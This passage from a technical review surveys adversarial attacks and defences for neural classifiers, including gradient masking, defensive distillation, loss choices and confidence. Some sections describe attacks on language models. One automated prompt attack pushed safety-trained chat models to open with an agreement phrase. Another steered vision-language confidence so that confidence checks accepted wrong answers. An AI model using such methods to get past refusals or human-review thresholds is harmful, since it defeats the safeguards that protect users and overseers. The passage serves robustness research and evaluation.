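Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) report much larger effects on images in *Random Logit Scaling*. Their defence multiplies the logits by a new random factor for every query, for example between 0.5 and 1,000, so it never changes a prediction. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 against attackers who could make 10,000 queries and change each pixel value by up to 0.05.

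The success rate fell from 100% to 43.05% for Square Attack, a random search over square patches of noise, and from 100% to 1.56% for Bandit, which estimates the gradient from the scores.

These figures combine two effects, because large factors saturate the scores and the random changes between queries make them hard to compare. In a separate test on 2,000 images, averaging ten queries per step gave the attacker only limited help, raising Square Attack's success rate from 36.34% to 42.53%.

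Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has limited effect against attackers who use only the predicted label. In principle, an attacker who sees all the scores could also cancel the random factor by dividing one logit difference by another. The loss that Croce and Hein designed to replace cross-entropy in attacks uses such a ratio.

### Overconfidence by accident

Raina and colleagues found that adversarial training can create the same illusion unintentionally. They adapted Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) from images to text. On Rotten Tomatoes, the model trained with DDi had an accuracy of 61.07% under PWWS, compared with 26.70% for a standard form of adversarial training. But the DDi model's average confidence was 99.97%, and after recalibration its accuracy under PWWS fell to 23.08%.

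They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which divides each training gradient by its length. Gradients would normally shrink late in training and slow the growth of the logits, but normalisation keeps the updates large. Without normalisation, the DDi model's average confidence was 96.98%.

Adding normalisation to ordinary training had a similar effect. Average confidence rose to 99.96% and accuracy under PWWS rose to 53.03%, but recalibration reduced that accuracy to 21.36%. When Raina and colleagues left normalisation out, four common forms of adversarial training showed no illusion of robustness, as recalibration changed their accuracy under PWWS by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

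Some versions of DDi did make the model more robust. When DDi took seven steps instead of three to search for adversarial examples during training, accuracy under PWWS was 40.06% before recalibration and 31.21% afterwards. About nine points of the measured accuracy were illusory, but the recalibrated accuracy was still almost eleven points above the ordinary model's 20.42%. A model can be both highly confident and more robust, and resetting the temperature helps to separate the two effects.

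Reusing adversarial examples from another model was less effective. Raina and colleagues tested PWWS examples made for the ordinary model on the three-step DDi model, which was still 50.00% accurate. Walter and colleagues' examples transferred perfectly because their rescaled networks shared one decision boundary. A separately trained model has its own boundary, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the model is robust.

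### Confident inputs within one network

Rescaling can flatten the loss and defeat attacks by saturating the softmax, without making any decision more stable. It cannot be used to test whether the inputs that a network classifies most confidently lie farther from the boundary. With two classes, changing the scale preserves both the confidence ranking of the inputs and their distances from the boundary, so any rank correlation between confidence and distance is the same at every scale.

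The design also does not cover changes of temperature during training, as in defensive distillation, an early defence. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) studies such changes for image classifiers, and Raina and colleagues study them for text. In those experiments the weights adapt to the temperature, so the decision boundary can move.

Walter and colleagues compared different images within one network. Images with lower relative sharpness at the original scale tended to have wider basins. The correlation was strong on CIFAR-10 and weaker on CIFAR-100.

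A wider basin could mean that the boundary is farther away, but saturation could also widen it. In the two-class calculation, raising the starting margin from 3 to 7.5 while keeping the distance to the boundary fixed widens the basin from 39% to 70% of that distance. Relative sharpness also depends on the length of the feature vector, so the correlation is not a direct test of confidence.

The adversarially trained ResNet shows more clearly that a network can have wider basins without being more confident. It was less confident than the ordinary network, but its basins were about 20 times as wide, even though the Hessian traces were similar, at about 1.0 and 0.6.

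## Defences that relied on saturation, and the attacks that tested them

Some defences produce saturation during training instead of rescaling a finished network. A network trained this way might really be harder to fool. Researchers could not rule this out by algebra alone, so they had to test it with attacks.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation normally trains a small network to copy a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used it to copy a network into another of the same size. Their method has four steps:

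1. Train a network with its logits divided by a high temperature $T$, such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the pixels. Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to retain this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. But the training loss depends on $z/T$, so to reach the same confidence at a temperature of 100, the network must produce logits about 100 times larger. Suppose the scaled margin during training is 3, which gives a two-class confidence of 0.953. At temperature 1 the margin is 300, and the other class has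 a probability of about $10^{-130}$, too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, which picks the pixels that, when changed, most push the network towards a chosen wrong class, and sets them to an extreme value. The attack could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels in an image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. For each network, they took 100 images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes.

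| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, $T = 1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, $T = 5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, $T = 20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, $T = 100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation at temperature 1 made little difference, so the drop came from the temperature and not from the softer labels alone. Distillation at temperature 100 also shrank the gradients. The average gradient size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Saturation alone could explain these tiny gradients, though Papernot and colleagues read them as evidence of a smoother and more robust classifier.

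In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

### Carlini and Wagner's reply

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, published the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) defeated the defence. They distilled an MNIST network at a temperature of 100. The absolute values of its logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Dividing the logits by 100 inside the attack restored the gradients. With two other small changes, the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, altering about 36 pixels on average.

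Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded on 86% of images and altered about 45 pixels. These figures remove the evidence that distillation helped, but they don't show that it made the network easier to attack, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for the distilled network.

The original attack could fail even without vanishing gradients. One version bypassed the softmax and used the logits directly, but it weighted all logit changes equally, a flaw that larger logits made worse. Raising an unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the prediction, yet it counted as much as changing the top logit by 10.

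A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three stronger attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change to an image. On distilled networks, all three found adversarial examples for 100% of the images tested. On MNIST, the average Euclidean size of the changes had almost no correlation with the training temperature (−0.05).

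Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. The MNIST figures support this, since the attack's average change to an image was 1.76 for the ordinary network and 2.2 for the distilled one. The increase on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60, is harder to dismiss. Either the distilled network was somewhat more robust or the attack was less efficient against it, and the 100% success rate does not show which.

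Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and required the wrong class's logit to exceed every other logit by a set margin. With a margin of 40, all of the examples also fooled the distilled network. A margin of about 20 was enough for examples made on one ordinary network to fool another.

Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why. Katzir and Elovici (2019) later showed in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* that the method works without rescaling if the attacker aims at a particular wrong class. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label, which is almost flat at a confident correct prediction. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the wrong label, which is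 steep at the same prediction because, measured against that label, the prediction is a confident mistake.

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, tested distillation on CIFAR-10 against a repeated fast gradient sign attack that could change each pixel value by up to 3/255. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 93.53% to 15.01%. When they aimed the same attack at the class "car", the success rate was 57.36% without distillation and 57.22% with it.

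### Saturation before the softmax

A network can also saturate in its earlier layers. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, took the idea from biological neurons, parts of which behave like switches. During training they penalised each artificial neuron for the distance between its input and a flat part of its activation function. For the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, they used the slope as the penalty. This pushes the neurons' outputs towards 0 or 1, where a small change in the input has little effect.

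Nayebi and Ganguli tested the networks on MNIST, using the fast gradient sign method with changes of 0.25 per pixel. A saturated convolutional network classified 98.45% of the altered images correctly, compared with 5.62% for an ordinary network and 83.83% for one with adversarial training. They also reported robustness against iterative attacks.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge trained their own saturated networks and attacked them in two ways (*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, 2017).

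| Saturated network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, standard attack | Accuracy, stabilised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the sigmoid network, every entry of the computed gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. The fast gradient sign method adds nothing to an image when the gradient is zero, so most of the "attacked" images were identical to the originals. To stabilise the attack, Brendel and Bethge calculated the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids and tested the altered image on the original network. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, and scaling down the last layer's output was enough to stabilise the attack.

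Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. They also tested only the one-step attack, not the claims about iterative attacks. Still, their comment gives a simple explanation for the main result that does not require the networks to be robust.

Tuna and colleagues knew about masking and produced it on purpose. Katzir and Elovici had argued that a defence cannot block targeted attacks without making the network untrainable, because training needs the same gradients. Tuna and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by using a different temperature in training and in use. They passed each logit through a sigmoid or through tanh, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, before applying the softmax. With tanh, the chain rule adds a factor to the gradient:

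$$1 - \tanh^2(z)$$

For CIFAR-10, they divided $z$ by 50 during training and removed the division afterwards. At $z = 50$, the factor is 0.42 during training, which is large enough for the network to learn. Once the division is removed, the factor is about $10^{-43}$, whichever label the attacker chooses. With changes of up to 6/255, the targeted attack succeeded 68.16% of the time on the ordinary network and 0.29% of the time on the tanh network. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 100% of the time on the ordinary network and 1.75% of the time on the tanh network.

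The tanh network is never confident, because with ten classes and scores limited to between −1 and 1, its top probability cannot exceed about 0.45. Its loss is still extremely flat, so a flat loss does not require high confidence.

The tanh is also an increasing function, so it leaves the predicted class unchanged except when rounding creates ties. An attacker with full access can therefore remove the tanh, attack the raw scores and use the resulting images against the complete network. Tuna and colleagues did not try this. All six of their attacks depend on gradients, and they ran no black-box attack, although they describe Square Attack as able to break defences that mask gradients. Their results show that six standard attacks fail, but the network may still have adversarial examples.

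### Gradient masking and its warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network, and none had a formal guarantee. The paper looked for gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient is not useful for finding them. Seven of the defences relied on "obfuscated gradients", the paper's term for masking that follows directly from a defence's design.

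Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients come from operations without a usable derivative, or from numerical instability. Stochastic gradients come from random choices inside the defence. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep computations, such as a loop that cleans up the image over many steps. A saturated softmax also makes gradients vanish, but when rounding turns them into zeros, they better fit the description of shattered gradients.

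When a defence included a step with no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues kept the step when computing the prediction but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. For defences that made random choices, they averaged gradients over those choices. For defences with deep loops, they avoided the loops by rewriting the input in terms of other variables. These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy and the others to 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's robustness below what its paper had claimed.

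Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has failed because of masking.

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative attack is stronger, so it has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a gradient attack | The gradient attacker has more information |
| An attack with no size limit fails on some images | With unlimited changes, every classifier can be fooled |
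| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | A useful gradient should lead to them |
| A larger size limit does not raise the success rate | The larger region offers more possible changes |

Tuna and colleagues' results show the last sign. When they doubled the permitted change on MNIST from 0.1 to 0.2, the repeated attack's success rate rose from 34.20% to 98.19% against the ordinary network but fell from 0.19% to 0.08% against the tanh network.

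The second sign appears in Croce and Hein's tests of published defences. One CIFAR-10 network was 89.48% accurate under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy, but only 35.82% accurate under the black-box Square Attack. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list can miss cases, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients.

### Losses that ignore the logit scale

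Dividing the logits by the training temperature works if the attacker knows what to divide by. A more general solution is to attack a loss that does not contain the softmax. Carlini and Wagner used the largest wrong logit minus the true class's logit:

$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

This is the logit margin with its sign reversed, so a saturated softmax cannot shrink its gradient. The loss still grows with the logit scale, however, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme scale could in principle mask this gradient too. They therefore divided by a second difference of logits:

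$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, and DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". In the cat example, with logits 2, 1 and −1, the DLR loss is −1/3. Multiplying the logits by five gives −5/15, the same value, although it brings the cross-entropy close to zero. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either, and neither operation changes the network's decision.

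The measured accuracy of some defences depended heavily on the attack's loss function. The network that kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack had 0% under a targeted attack with the DLR loss. Across the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested, the largest gap between accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and accuracy under the best attack was 89 percentage points. For the targeted DLR attack, the largest gap was less than 12 points.

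Masking can also result from logits that are too small. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) studied 19 networks trained to be robust. One of them had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above 0.51. It kept 52.34% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack. Rescaling the logits to a fixed range, only inside the attack, reduced its accuracy to 18.29%. Further changes to the attack, including adding random noise to the outputs, reduced it to 7.54%.

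On the same network, attacks with Carlini and Wagner's loss reduced accuracy to 47.78%, while attacks with the DLR loss reduced it to 21.33%, so removing the softmax was not enough when the loss still depended on the scale of the logits. The DLR loss is not always the strongest, since on another of the 19 networks it reduced accuracy to 47.05% and cross-entropy reduced it to 45.83%.

Rescaling by a fixed factor is less dependable. Hitaj and colleagues found that the factor of ten that exposed GAIRAT's weakness raised another adversarially trained network's measured accuracy from 46.79% to 68.63%. Even trying several factors may miss the worst case. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested four factors, from 0.1 to 100, on several defences. GAIRAT and MAIL tended to lose accuracy as the factor rose, but for the paper's own method, AutoAttack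 lowered accuracy further than the rescaled attacks did.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss and the other uses the targeted DLR loss. The third attack searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For 48 of the 49 deterministic networks, Croce and Hein found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

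Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Researchers still use AutoAttack as a standard test. Yu, Xu and colleagues compared their rescaled attack with it in 2025, and Chiron and colleagues ran it alongside their robustness certificates in 2026.

Passing this test is still weak evidence that a defence is robust, because only a certificate can show that no attack can succeed. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender must show this, since one successful attack is enough to refute a defence.

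Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, show how wrong even AutoAttack can be. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier and trained only that network, with tiny steps and for at most one pass through the data. A 50-step PGD attack with five restarts then lowered the accuracy by only a few percentage points, although every component had a usable derivative and they had ruled out numerical errors as the cause. An attack that bypassed the gradient masking succeeded almost every time. A gradient can therefore be of little use to an attacker even when it is nonzero and correctly calculated.

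Black-box attacks were partly effective against these models, so Boytsov and colleagues combined three of the models and chose one at random for each query. That defeated the black-box attacks as well. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences contains only gradient attacks.

In their most striking CIFAR-10 result, they built the combined model on adversarially trained classifiers. Its accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack they designed with full knowledge of how the model works. They recommend adaptive attacks for testing any claim of robustness. The 18.2% is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a better attack could lower it further.

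## Confidently wrong inputs: what is measured after the boundary is crossed

Attacks that continue after changing the predicted class tend to produce confident mistakes. Several researchers have measured how the loss, its curvature and the confidence change as these attacks proceed.

### Sharpness along a ten-step attack

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) trained four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11) separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked the test images with ten steps of PGD, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. After every step they recorded the relative sharpness of the last layer and the loss for the true label.

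On CIFAR-10, average sharpness rose at first, began to fall around the third step and ended close to zero in all four networks. The loss kept climbing before it levelled off. Walter and colleagues named the final region the "uncanny valley" because the loss surface there is very flat but the prediction is wrong. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a flat one. In their 2026 paper, Walter and colleagues reported the same rise and fall in four earlier layers of the WideResNet, which fits their proof that the curvature in earlier layers comes from the output.

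The uncertainty factor in the sharpness formula explains the pattern. With two classes this factor is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the predicted class changes. Suppose the true class starts with a logit margin of 6, and each attack step lowers that margin by 3.

| Step | True logit minus wrong logit | Confidence | Loss for the true label | Slope, $1-p$ | $2p(1-p)$ |
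|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998, correct | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.953, correct | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5, tie | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.953, wrong | 3.05 | 0.953 | 0.090 |
| 4 | −6 | 0.998, wrong | 6.00 | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| 10 | −24 | almost exactly 1, wrong | 24.0 | almost exactly 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At step 4, the image has the same confidence and curvature as at step 0, but the prediction is wrong. Sharpness also depends on the length of the feature vector, which may grow during an attack, but by step 10 it would have to be about 80,000 times longer to keep the sharpness at its peak value.

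The initial sharpness on CIFAR-100 fits the same explanation. Walter and colleagues connect it with the networks' poorer test performance on that dataset. Networks also tend to be less confident on CIFAR-100, as the median confidences in *ADS-C* illustrated, so the uncertainty factor is larger before the attack begins.

Walter and colleagues write that the peak in sharpness marks the decision boundary. This is exact for two classes but approximate for ten. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give an uncertainty factor of 0.66, while a tie on the boundary, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, gives 0.5. Sharpness can therefore peak before or after the predicted class changes. The published curves also average over images that cross the boundary at different steps.

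"Flat" here means low curvature, not a vanishing gradient. The plotted loss uses the true label, so it is steep where the model is confidently wrong. It kept rising after the class changed, which it could not have done if the input gradient had vanished at that point. It probably levelled off because the perturbation reached its size limit. In the 2026 paper, Walter and colleagues used a step size of 2/255, so a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit of 8/255 after four steps.

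Adversarial training delays the fall in sharpness. In 2024 Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets against pixel changes limited to between 1/255 and 8/255, then attacked them with 20 steps and a limit of 12/255. The larger the limit used in training, the later sharpness peaked during the attack. For networks trained with limits above 5/255, the attacked images stayed in sharp regions to the end. When they raised the attack to 50 steps and 24/255, the images ended in flat regions again. So whether an attacked image ends in a flat region depends partly on how far past the boundary the attack can push it.

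### A weaker result for language models

Walter and colleagues also tested three language models trained to refuse harmful requests: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. An automated attack altered each of 100 prompts over 100 rounds to make the model begin its reply with a specific phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here is a script". The loss in this experiment measures how unlikely that phrase is, so it falls as the attack succeeds.

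For Vicuna, average sharpness rose and then slowly declined. The decline was less pronounced for Guanaco, and the prompts for Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. Walter and colleagues found individual prompts for all three models where sharpness clearly rose and then fell. They attribute the weak result to the attack, which has to replace whole tokens (words or parts of words) and cannot make arbitrarily small changes. They expect stronger attacks to reach flatter regions more often.

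The sharpness formula suggests a related reason. An average loss of 0.5 per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.61 for each token of the desired reply. A model may well produce the reply at that level, but its predictions are far from saturated. The experiment shows that a successful attack on a language model can end in a flat region, but it gives no reason to expect this in general.

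### Why confidence rises when the attack continues

The attack on the image classifiers raises the loss for the true label, and this loss has no upper limit. The loss stays steep past the boundary, so the attack still has a gradient to follow. Once one wrong class has most of the probability, the attack mainly widens that class's lead, which raises confidence in the mistake.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks instead search for the smallest change that produces a chosen class, with an optional margin. If the margin is zero, the altered image ends up close to the boundary, where curvature is high and confidence is about 0.5 in the two-class case. An adversarial example can therefore have almost any confidence, depending on when the attack stops.

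In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) examined how far an attack can raise the top logit after confidence reaches 1. Their ResNet-50 classified a photograph as an arctic fox with a confidence of 0.99 and a top logit of about 20. They made three altered versions that the network classified as "radio", all with a confidence of 1 but with top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any genuine image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52. They called such altered images over-optimised adversarial examples.

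A year later, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) gave a geometric explanation in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. For a linear classifier, each extra step toward the wrong class moves the image farther from the boundary and raises that class's logit. Ozbulak and colleagues also ran two attacks on ResNet-50 for 100 steps each and averaged the results over 1,000 adversarial examples. Confidence jumped to 100% within a few steps, but the top logit kept rising. Because the logits of these images can exceed those of any genuine image, the paper proposes a logit threshold to detect them, though an attacker could avoid detection by stopping earlier.

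An attacker can also hide the growth of the logits by raising those of two wrong classes together. In the 2018 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues did this with a photograph of an apple. Across three versions, the confidence in "radio" fell from 0.75 to 0.71 and then 0.57, while the top logit grew from about 39 to 190 and then 523. The second-highest logit was just below the top one each time.

They also tested whether 2,000 adversarial examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50. More of them did as the optimisation continued, even after confidence on VGG-16 had reached 100%. In the version with two wrong classes, confidence stayed near 60% while the success rate on ResNet-50 increased. Confidence was a poor guide to how well an adversarial example would work on another network.

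### Arbitrarily high confidence far from the data

A network can also be confident about an input that does not resemble any class. Galloway and colleagues found such inputs by adjusting noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from linear layers and ReLU units have such inputs in almost every direction.

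The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line can never re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.

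In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ gains on all the others at a constant rate, so its confidence approaches one. For example, if two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and constants of 0 and 1, the first class leads by $0.2\alpha - 1$. At $\alpha = 5$ the two are tied, and at $\alpha = 50$ the lead is 9, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.9999. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

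A higher temperature does not prevent this, because it divides the lead by a constant while the lead grows without limit. A different architecture can prevent it. Hein and colleagues also proved that the probabilities become almost equal far from the data in a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples. The cause is therefore how a ReLU network extends its logits beyond the data, not the softmax alone.

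The theorem does not apply directly to images, since pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, and both networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the resulting images.

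They also measured average confidence on more ordinary inputs. In the table, SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. Adjusted noise is noise that an attack changed by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise confidence. For the attacked test images, the limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets.

| Training data | Test images | Noise | Adjusted noise | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
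| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

All four networks were more confident on attacked images than on genuine ones. The limit of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 that Walter and colleagues used, so these attacks could continue well past the boundary.

Training can reduce confidence on such inputs. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise, including noise that an attack had adjusted. On CIFAR-10, average confidence fell to 0.112 on adjusted noise and to 0.633 on attacked test images, while accuracy on genuine images did not fall. But multiplying noise by a large enough factor (median 45.3) still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem predicts.

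Unfamiliar inputs do not usually have this effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023) tested networks on data that differed from the training data in more natural ways, such as noisy photographs, sketches and reviews by new groups of customers. The more the data differed, the closer the predictions came to the overall class frequencies in the training set, which usually means low confidence. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced shorter feature vectors in the later layers, so the constants added in each layer largely determined the output.

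The two findings are compatible. Multiplying an image by a large factor eventually makes the logits grow, whereas noise or a change of style tends to shrink the features. The table's noise column also agrees with Kang and colleagues, because unadjusted noise always received less confidence than the test images. They name adversarial inputs as an exception to their pattern. An attack searches for the unusual changes that increase a wrong logit, and an average over natural changes reveals little about them.

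### Steering confidence while the answer stays the same

An attacker may want to change a model's confidence without changing its decision, because some systems accept an answer only if the model's confidence is high enough and otherwise pass the question to a person. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of check in models that answer written questions about images. They note that earlier attacks on image classifiers had already changed confidence without changing the predicted class, and they extended the test to complete written answers.

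The study used four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and three sets of questions. For each of the 12 combinations, it selected 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The attack had access to the model's gradients and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It lowered the model's confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones. An altered image was accepted only if the model still produced exactly the same text.

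Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured confidence in seven ways. One used the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which is the closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence. Most of the others used small classifiers trained on the model's internal states. They scored each measure by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about correctness, and a score of 0 means every wrong answer ranks above every correct one.

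On unaltered images, the median score of the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. Under attack, it was 0.09 or lower in all 12 combinations. Of the 84 individual scores, 83 were below 0.5, including all 12 for the token probabilities, and the other was 0.52.

The attacker in this test knew which answers were correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also simulated an attacker who did not know and simply lowered high confidences and raised low ones. They could test this second attack fairly on only two of the seven measures, and the scores fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

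Keeping the answer fixed puts little restriction on confidence. The most likely token at each position must stay the same, but with two possible tokens its probability can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with a limit on how much the whole probability distribution could change at each position. With a limit of 0.2 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, 62% of the effect remained on average for one of the internal classifiers. In the two-token case, this limit still allows the most likely token's probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.7. With a limit of 0.05 nats, 36% remained.

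The scores depend only on the order of the confidences, so they do not show how far each one moved. If most confidences are close together, small shifts can reverse the order. The attack still had a large practical effect. The researchers set a confidence check to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the check accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

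Asking a second model to judge the answers helped only while the attacker had no access to it. The second model's average score was 0.66 on unaltered images, 0.57 on images made to attack the first model and 0.29 when the attacker could use the second model's gradients. The attack needs a separate search for every image, and strong JPEG compression removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which it could move the confidence. For long answers, the internal classifiers of two of the four models still scored about 0.6.

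A change to an image can thus lower a classifier's confidence without changing its decision. Because of this, and because attacks can continue past the boundary, neither high confidence nor a flat loss guarantees that a prediction is correct if someone may have altered the input.

The inputs in these experiments came from a search for errors or misleading confidence, or from outside the training data, so genuine photographs need to be considered separately. In the ten-step example, two steps removed a starting margin of 6, and at the same rate four steps would remove a margin of 12. If a network's margins shrink at similar rates for different photographs, its more confident correct predictions will lie farther from the boundary.

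## Do confident inputs lie farther from the boundary?

Researchers test whether images with larger logit margins lie farther from the decision boundary by estimating the distance for thousands of images and comparing the ranking by distance with the ranking by margin. Confidence ranks images exactly as the margin does when there are two classes, but the order can differ a little when there are more, because confidence also depends on the logits of the lower-ranked classes.

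### Margin consistency

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues made this comparison in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. Margin consistency means that logit margin and distance from the boundary rank inputs in the same order. They prove that a threshold on the margin can separate fragile inputs from robust ones, whatever size of change counts as dangerous, if and only if margin consistency holds. To see why it is necessary, suppose that image A has the larger margin but image B is farther from the boundary. For a change just large enough to flip A, only A is fragile. But any threshold that flags A also flags B, because B's margin is smaller.

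They estimated the distances with an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. This gives an upper limit on the distance, because the attack may miss a closer adversarial example. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary with the accuracy under AutoAttack. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

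Kendall's rank correlation measures the agreement between the rankings as the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A correlation of 0.75 means that the image with the larger margin is also farther from the boundary in 87.5% of pairs. All the networks in the table were adversarially trained.

| Networks | Number | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
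|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most networks | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 84% to 91% |
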